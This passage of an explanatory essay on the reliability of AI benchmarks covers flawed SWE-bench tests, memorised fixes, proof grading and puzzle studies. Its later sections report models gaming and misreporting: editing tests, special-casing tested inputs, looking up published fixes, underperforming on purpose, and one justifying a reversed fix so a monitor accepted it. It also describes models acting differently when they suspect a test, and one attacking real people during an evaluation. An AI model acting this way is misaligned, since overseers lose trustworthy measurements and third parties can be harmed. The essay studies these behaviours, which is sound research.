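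In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow: they required details of the reference patch that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to add support for type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The maintainers wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails with an import error.

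In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't request. One comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, where a single change fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem but failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

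If no correct solution could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, which put it within 3 points of that maximum. Slow progress near the end may therefore have been due more to the tests than to the models.

The ceiling is approximate. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated function name. The audit also left out the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to them because o3 usually solved them, so their tests must accept at least some solutions.

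In an earlier report for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 invalid and estimated that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, compared with at least 16.4% in OpenAI's audit. OpenAI examined more tasks with more reviewers, but part of the difference is probably a matter of judgement. In one task that Brand and Denain counted as invalid, the description mentions a failure with negative hours, and the tests also try negative minutes. Some programmers would say that a careful fix should handle both.

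### When a model remembers what the tests want

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One concerns Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of reasoning included the correct information that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and a statement that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

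Narrow tests give a large advantage to a model that remembers the original change. Suppose two models are equally good at programming and each solves 400 of the 418 sound tasks. If one also remembers what the tests require in 31 of the flawed tasks, it scores 86.2% and the other scores 80.0%. That 6.2-point gap is about as large as the rise in the best score over those six months. Memory may not account for all 31 of GPT-5.2's successes, since a model that knows a project's conventions can sometimes guess the right name.

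OpenAI then tested how much several companies' models remembered about the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference patch and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, changing its approach along the way. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks.

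Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames, and the line where it belonged, from little more than the task's number. This is hard to explain unless it had seen the change. Claude quoted a code comment word for word, but the reference patch deleted that comment, so Claude could have learned it from the project's older code without seeing the fix. OpenAI gave no count of the tasks each model remembered. The probe therefore shows that exposure was common to models from all three companies, but not how many points it added to their scores.

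### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and cover several programming languages. The same probe had found fewer and milder signs of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete reference patch. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, reports that the company audited the new benchmark too. An automated filter read the tasks, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and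 judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

As before, the flaws included overly strict tests and missing requirements, but some tasks also had misleading descriptions. Other tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents judged it to be so in 4.1%.

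These figures don't fit the idea that most broken tasks are unsolvable. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones, so at least 105 passes were on tasks they called broken. About 69 of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so a model could pass them easily. Even if it passed all of those, at least 36 passes were on tasks where hidden or misleading requirements should have made a correct solution likely to fail. Using the agents' lower counts, that minimum is 26. The models may have guessed or remembered the requirements, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

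Models may be recalling solutions they have memorised. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI acknowledged evidence of memorisation beside the SWE-Bench Pro score it published at the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic reported something similar for both benchmarks in its notes for Claude Opus 4.7.

However, broken tasks can't explain most of the rise. The benchmark had the same tasks at the start, when the best score was 23.3%, or 170 passes. Even if all 170 were on sound tasks, that model solved only 35% of the sound tasks. At the end, even if the best model passed all 249 broken tasks, it must also have passed 338 of the 482 sound ones, or 70%. The pass rate on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled. Some of that increase could come from memory or from weak tests that the audit missed, but it would take a great deal of both to explain all of it.

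OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, so outsiders can't calculate a score on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, along with an audit trail that lists what reviewers found, which unstated details the tests require and what the developers did about leaks.

### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

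OpenAI's first audit concentrated on tasks that models failed, so it could reveal little about wrong solutions that passed. Two related projects looked for such solutions by writing more tests.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on the reference patch and the agents' patches. When the two behaved differently, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values. The original test removes x and y from the same rows. The patch from IBM's agent drops missing values from each column separately, which works if both are missing from the same rows. If only one x value is missing, the columns have different lengths and the program stops with an error.

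The new tests showed that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found mistakes in the program that reads the test results. When a test's name and description took up two lines, the program sometimes recorded the description as the name, so it looked for a test that didn't exist. Correcting this exposed 79 more wrong patches. Individual scores changed little. Amazon's agent, the leader at the time, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the agent in second place.

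Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched much harder. Their method has two stages, both of which rely mainly on GPT-5.

1. The model writes tests for the parts of the program that the reference patch affects, including lines that the original tests never run. It then loosens any test that seems tied to the wording or structure of the reference patch.
2. The model writes subtly wrong versions of the reference patch that still pass. Three models' votes decide which versions are really wrong, and GPT-5 writes new tests to catch them.

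The researchers applied the result to 11,041 patches by the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests.

| Added tests | Tasks where a patch newly failed | Patches newly rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 disputed tasks | 206 | 1,683 | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS | 251 | 2,184 | 14.6 points |

The full set of tests rejected 19.8% of the patches, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, nearly half contained faulty logic, and many others fixed only part of the problem.

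Stricter tests can easily reject correct patches. When Yu, Cao and colleagues checked their own tests, they found 53 tasks where the tests would reject valid alternatives to the reference patch. They rewrote those tests before calculating the final figures. Their conclusion doesn't depend on these tasks, since leaving them out still gives 1,683 rejections, or 15% of the patches.

Whether a patch is wrong can also depend on what the task should require. In their main example, the task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out this step but passed, because the original test used a password that was already text. They would fail the added test, which uses a numeric password. But the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, so OpenAI's reviewers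 might have called the added test too wide. A test suite that catches every oversight will usually enforce some unstated requirements.

The 62.2% score is therefore only partly corrected. SWE-ABS kept the original tests, so a correct solution that failed a narrow test still counts as a failure. The audits found both incorrect solutions that passed and correct solutions that failed, but neither audit gives the net effect on any agent's score.

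The changes in ranking are less informative than the fall in scores. The top agent dropped to fifth place, but the five leading agents had been within 2.4 points of each other before the new tests. Afterward, the first and fifth were 3.2 points apart. With 500 tasks, a single score near these levels has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither ranking is reliable.

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues also tried SWE-ABS on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, chosen from those that at least one agent had passed. New tests exposed a wrong patch for 97 of them, a higher rate than on SWE-bench Verified, even though the best agent's original score was 33 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Even a perfect test suite would check only how code behaves, and a maintainer may reject working code for other reasons.

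### Right answers and valid proofs

Mathematics benchmarks such as AIME avoid many of these problems because each answer is a single number. A correct number is still weak evidence of a sound argument. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for all positive integers k such that

(1 / (n + 1)) × (C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ)

is a whole number for every positive integer n. Trying n = 2 gives (2ᵏ + 2) / 3, which is a whole number only when k is even. A few more trials suggest that every even k works, and that is the right answer. The hard part is to prove it for every n, and a grader that checks only the answer would never look for that proof.

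In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested eleven reasoning models on all six USAMO problems. They ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, so leaked solutions could not have helped them. Each model tried each problem four times. Four judges with experience of national olympiad teams or team selection marked each proof out of 7, with two judges per problem. The researchers also had three models grade the same proofs, using the same marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows average totals out of 42 for seven of the eleven models.

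| Model | Human judges | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

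The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 but earned only 5% of the available marks on USAMO. Part of that gap is due to difficulty, since contestants qualify for USAMO by doing well in contests such as AIME. The models' mistakes suggest that their training also contributed. They often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held, which works well when a problem asks only for a number but leaves a proof incomplete. They also tended to put a final answer in a box even when the problem asked for a proof. On the problem above, Alibaba's QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed only the number 2.

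Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but these models almost always claimed success. Petrov and colleagues recorded only two attempts, both by o3, in which the model admitted it couldn't give a rigorous solution.

The scores from early 2025 showed a real weakness in that generation of models, but they went out of date quickly. DeepSeek's May 2025 update earned six times as many marks as the original model, although it came out after the problems were public and the judges could tell which model they were grading. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Google DeepMind announcement cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025).

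Proofs are still hard to grade automatically. In the 2025 test, o3-mini gave its highest mark to QwQ, whose proofs human judges gave almost no credit, and it scored its own proofs 22 times as high as the humans did. Of the model judges, o4-mini agreed most closely with the humans, but it favoured answers from OpenAI's models. Training a model on rewards from judges like these would teach it to write proofs that look convincing, whether or not they are correct.

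Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, ran a newer test. They took correct solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors in them, such as a lemma used without justification, to make 48 solutions of varying quality. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

where Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i marks and the other gives j, Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance, and wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Squaring the difference makes a large disagreement count for far more than several small ones. Giving 7 marks instead of 0 counts 49 times as much as giving 7 instead of 6.

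Two human experts scored 0.76. With ordinary prompting, no model reached 0.70, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model scored 0.53, which is the more relevant figure for new mathematics, where nobody has a correct solution to compare with. The sample was small, at 48 solutions to six problems, and planted errors may be harder or easier to notice than the mistakes models make naturally.

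Developers can avoid this kind of judgement by having a model write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, which a program can check line by line. The check is extremely reliable as long as the formal statement matches the intended theorem. But Petrov and colleagues note that a small slip can make the program reject an otherwise sound proof. Formal checking therefore prevents most wrong acceptances but leads to more rejections.

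### Apple's puzzles and the limits of a failed attempt

A grader can judge every attempt correctly and still mislead people about what a model can do. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a study by Apple researchers, compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with versions that didn't use long reasoning. It tested them on four puzzles of gradually increasing size, and a simulator checked every move. Newspapers reported the study as evidence that reasoning models break down on hard problems.

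On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table uses an estimate of about 10 tokens per move. Its last column shows the chance of a perfect solution if a model has a 99% chance of getting each move right.

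| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 |

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Some of its objections can still be checked.

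One problem was that the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, which is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13 or more. A model was therefore certain to fail at those larger sizes, even if it could work out the solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials.

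Another grading problem concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team tested such cases and counted every attempt as a failure, so even a model that correctly explained why the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

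In a third puzzle, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have spent effort on something that earned no extra credit.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. They also showed that output limits can't explain the main result. With 8 disks, the models' first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before they reached the limit. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models were ending their answers early to keep them short, citing an output that gave this as the reason for stopping. Stopping early may explain some short answers, but not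 an illegal move near the start.

In an independent replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at about 8 disks, but it handled solvable river crossings with as many as 100 pairs. Those crossings are easier than their size suggests, because a four-seat boat lets one pair ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

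Researchers still disagree about why models fail on the Tower of Hanoi. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the puzzle at 10 disks, shuffled the labels to rule out memorised solutions, and asked for longer and longer opening sequences. Accuracy collapsed as the paper's model predicts when small random errors accumulate, and the paper takes this as evidence against a failure of reasoning. The last column of the table shows how sharp such a collapse can look. Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate, though, because errors must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect over the 31 moves needed for 5 disks, but with 8 disks it made its first mistake around move 40, which implies an error rate of 2 or 3% per move.

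The central observation still holds in a narrower form, which is that models break down beyond some length when they have to carry out a long exact procedure in text, without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports sharp collapses in performance on nine kinds of puzzle, with models up to GPT-5 Pro. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models got 1% of the longest tasks exactly right by reasoning alone and 88% when they could write and run code.

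Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on purpose, comparing them to software that does a student's integrals in an exam. Their results show how models perform when calculating unaided, but someone who wants to know whether a model can solve the problem should let it use a computer. The broader suggestion that reasoning models had reached a fundamental barrier has held up less well. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at block-stacking problems, which closely resemble one of Apple's four puzzles, and still perform well when the problems are disguised.

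## Shortcuts during a test and models that recognise tests

When tests check too little, a model can pass by accident with a faulty solution. It can also pass by avoiding the task, for instance by changing the tests or finding a published solution. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

### Why training can favour a shortcut

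Suppose a model tries a hard programming task eight times during RLVR. Seven honest attempts fail, and one passes by using a shortcut. The GRPO formula gives the shortcut an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure −0.38. When the model can't yet do a task, no correct solution competes with the shortcut.

Tools make shortcuts easier to find. A model that answers a contest question in plain text can do little except work out the answer, recall it or guess. An agent working on a software project can read and edit files, run programs and often search the web, any of which may lead it to the tests or to an existing answer.

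Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, asked whether reinforcement learning also teaches a more general tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The second copy read the reverse. Their measure is

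grader gap = first copy's use of the style − second copy's use of the style

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap tended to grow during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The model's preferences between other authorities changed much less. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured an open model that Redwood Research had trained to take shortcuts. Its gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

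Following a grader's taste in coding style is harmless, and *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the part of o3's training it examined. The experiment therefore shows a growing sensitivity to the grader, which could lead to shortcuts where the grader is easy to satisfy.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

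When a model passes an ordinary test, the score doesn't show how it did so. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that the tests contradict the instructions, which means a model can pass only by taking a shortcut.

- In the one-off version, they changed the expected result of a single test. One task asks for a function that counts certain numbers. For one input the right count is 2, but the altered test demands 3.
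- In the conflicting version, they kept the original test and added a copy that expects a different result, so the tests also contradict each other.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered task whose tests still passed with the original solution or with unchanged code. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task, so an ideal model would score zero.

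| Model | Passed one-off SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that gave the required result only in the tested cases. Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally take more shortcuts, but Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 took fewer than the older, weaker Sonnet 3.7. The kind of task mattered even more. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short and usually fit in one file.

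The rates also depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one, while the choice of prompt did not significantly change scores on the original benchmark. The loosest prompt included instructions both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. Doing both is impossible on these tasks, so it is a little harsh to call every pass with that prompt cheating. But rates for GPT-5 and o3 were still above 85% with a prompt that had no mention of passing the tests.

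Some models took fewer shortcuts when they could end the task by asking for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's shortcut rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

We can't tell from these rates how much of an ordinary SWE-bench score comes from shortcuts, because impossible tasks can't be passed honestly and SWE-bench normally hides its tests. When Zhong and colleagues also hid the tests, the rate fell almost to zero, although scores on the original tasks fell too. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* leaves open whether the behaviour comes from pretraining, later training or practice in environments that were easy to exploit.

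To find shortcuts on ordinary tasks, testers have to check what the agent did, and they usually give that job to another model, called a monitor. Claude models used as monitors caught 86 to 89% of the shortcuts on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Opus 4.1 wrote a correct fix, reversed it after a test failed, and justified the change as support for older code, which the monitor accepted.

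### Finding the answer online

Hiding the tests doesn't stop an agent from looking up a solution that is on the web. SWE-bench and its successors use bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent with web access or the project's full history may be able to find the fix, even if the model didn't see it in training.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. Jain then removed the project history and blocked nearly all web access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

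Blocking the web also removes documentation and other legitimate help, so lost access to answers may explain only part of a drop in score. Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which suggests that this help makes little difference on these tasks, at least for that model. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but the largest drop it published was for its own product.

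The restriction changes how much models appear to have improved. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8's apparent lead over Opus 4.6 fell by about 60%, from 14.8 points with normal access (91.2% against 76.3%) to 6.0 points with restricted access (82.0% against 76.1%), with both models at maximum effort. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each scored less than 4 points lower with restricted access. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later project history from its test environments, which closes one of the two routes.

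BrowseComp tests how well models search the web for answers that are meant to be hard to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that the company lowered the model's BrowseComp scores in March, a month after its release, because a better detector had found more answers reached in unintended ways. With a single agent, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. With multiple agents, the detector flagged 11 problems, which Anthropic reran with the leaked material blocked. The agents still got eight right, so the score only fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

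Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic marked nine single-agent answers wrong, which reduced the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. The corrections are small, but they cover only the cases that an earlier detector had missed.

### Three ways to score a shortcut

Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks but looks up the answers to 30 of the 80. Its score is 80% if testers count those 30 as successes, 50% if they count them as failures, and 71% (50 out of 70) if they exclude them as invalid runs.

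By Jain's figures, Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (87.1%), and about 401 of those passes used a retrieved fix.

| How testers treat a retrieved answer | Invented model | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As a success | 80% | 87% |
| As a failure | 50% | 32% |
| As an invalid run, left out | 71% | 72% |
| As an invalid run, repeated without access | depends on the new runs | 73% |

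(The last figure for Opus 4.8 comes from repeating every task, and the 72% leaves out only the lookups that succeeded.)

The 32% is far too low as a measure of programming skill. With restricted access, the model solved about 534 tasks. Even if it solved all 330 tasks outside the group of 401, it must have solved at least 204 inside that group, so it could work out at least half of the fixes it had looked up. Leaving out the runs in which it looked up fixes can make the score too high, because the remaining tasks are easier than the full set if a model mostly looks up answers to hard tasks. The close agreement between 72% and 73% may be a coincidence.

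Repeating the runs without access to published fixes is the best way to measure what the model can do alone, though it costs more. Counting a lookup as a success makes sense if the score is meant to show how well an agent handles bugs that someone has already fixed, but most bugs in a company's private code have no published fix.

### When a model suspects a test

In one SWE-bench Multilingual task, Jain's agent could not reproduce a bug because the test machine already had a repaired version of the program. The agent inferred that the problem had been solved and looked for the solution. Models that recognise an artificial situation can therefore take shortcuts, but researchers worry more about how this recognition affects tests of how models behave.

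AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The model did not necessarily believe this or act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the stricter standard used in Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

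Rates of test recognition from different studies are hard to compare. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised tests and adjusted to them 17% of the time, Kimi K2.6 60% and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly 80%. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions.

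A model that recognises a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems, so correct answers reached without a shortcut show that it has the skill. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of conduct, which are meant to show what a model would do when the consequences are real. If the model detects signs of a test, its behaviour may show only how it acts when tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate is

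0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.4%

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Its misbehaviour rate in testing is then about 1.4%. If it has the same suspicion in only 5% of real use, its rate there is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or 9.6%. Only about 40 of 1,000 test runs would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, as in most real use. If the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test, the suspicion doesn't bias the measured rate.

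During the part of o3's training that OpenAI examined, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, although the model reasoned more about grading and oversight in general on both kinds of test.

Skill scores are not entirely reliable, because a model can fail on purpose. OpenAI gave o3 questions after telling it that a high score would block its deployment. Deliberate underperformance and similar misconduct rose from 1.7% of samples at the end of capability training to 10.8% in the released model. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks those skills than a high score is that it has them. This matters little for most leaderboards, because developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks and models seldom have a reason to avoid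 them.

### How much recognition changes behaviour

The main reason for concern is a result that Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Covert misbehaviour went up when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and went down when they added it.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that one recent model, Fable 5.2, takes fewer shortcuts when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude models in a setting designed to tempt them into shortcuts, with and without an opening line that called it "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The line cut Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited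 the flaw, so its good record on obvious traps may be a poor guide to its work elsewhere. peralice did the research in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was right and in the other if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

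These results may have a common explanation. If models respond mainly to what they think the grader wants, as Højmark and colleagues' experiments suggest, recognising a test could improve or worsen their conduct depending on that guess. The line in peralice's experiment comes close to naming the objective, because it states that the test measures behaviour. Nobody has yet tested this explanation across all these settings, and the reliability of Hsu and Arnesen's comparison depends on how closely their tests match real use.

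Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation is artificial. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

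Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 doesn't settle this because, according to cheema, it gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Testers can suppress the model's internal signs of awareness and rerun the test to measure this effect. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to models' internals, which they often lack, to do this.

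## Whether gains in mathematics and code carry over to other tasks

Even if a model takes no shortcuts, a high score on AIME or LiveCodeBench shows only that it can solve contest problems. The score matters to people who want help with other work, such as doctors or editors, only if training on contest problems also makes the model better at that work.

### Why easy checking comes first

Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Sometimes checking is harder than proposing an answer. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

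In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei introduces "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties of a task that make this training easier.

1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
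4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

A contest problem has the first four properties once someone has written an answer key, and a programming task has them once someone has written good tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) depends on these properties. DeepSeek graded 512 attempts at every training step of R1-Zero, which would have been impractical if a specialist had needed an hour to grade each one.

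Wei points out that almost all popular benchmarks from the past ten years also have the first four properties. Benchmark averages therefore give most weight to the tasks that are easiest to train on. Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks, eight of which are easy to check. If a new model gains 20 points on each of those eight and 5 on each of the other two, the index rises by 17 points. For a user whose work has the opposite mix, the average gain is 8 points. Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", with much more skill at checkable tasks, like the spikes Karpathy described.

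Wei's main evidence for his law is that most benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because hard-to-check benchmarks seldom become popular. Most solved benchmarks would therefore be easy to check even if ease of checking made no difference to training. The law also doesn't predict how much practice on checkable tasks helps with other tasks.

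### One model trained on mathematics in two ways

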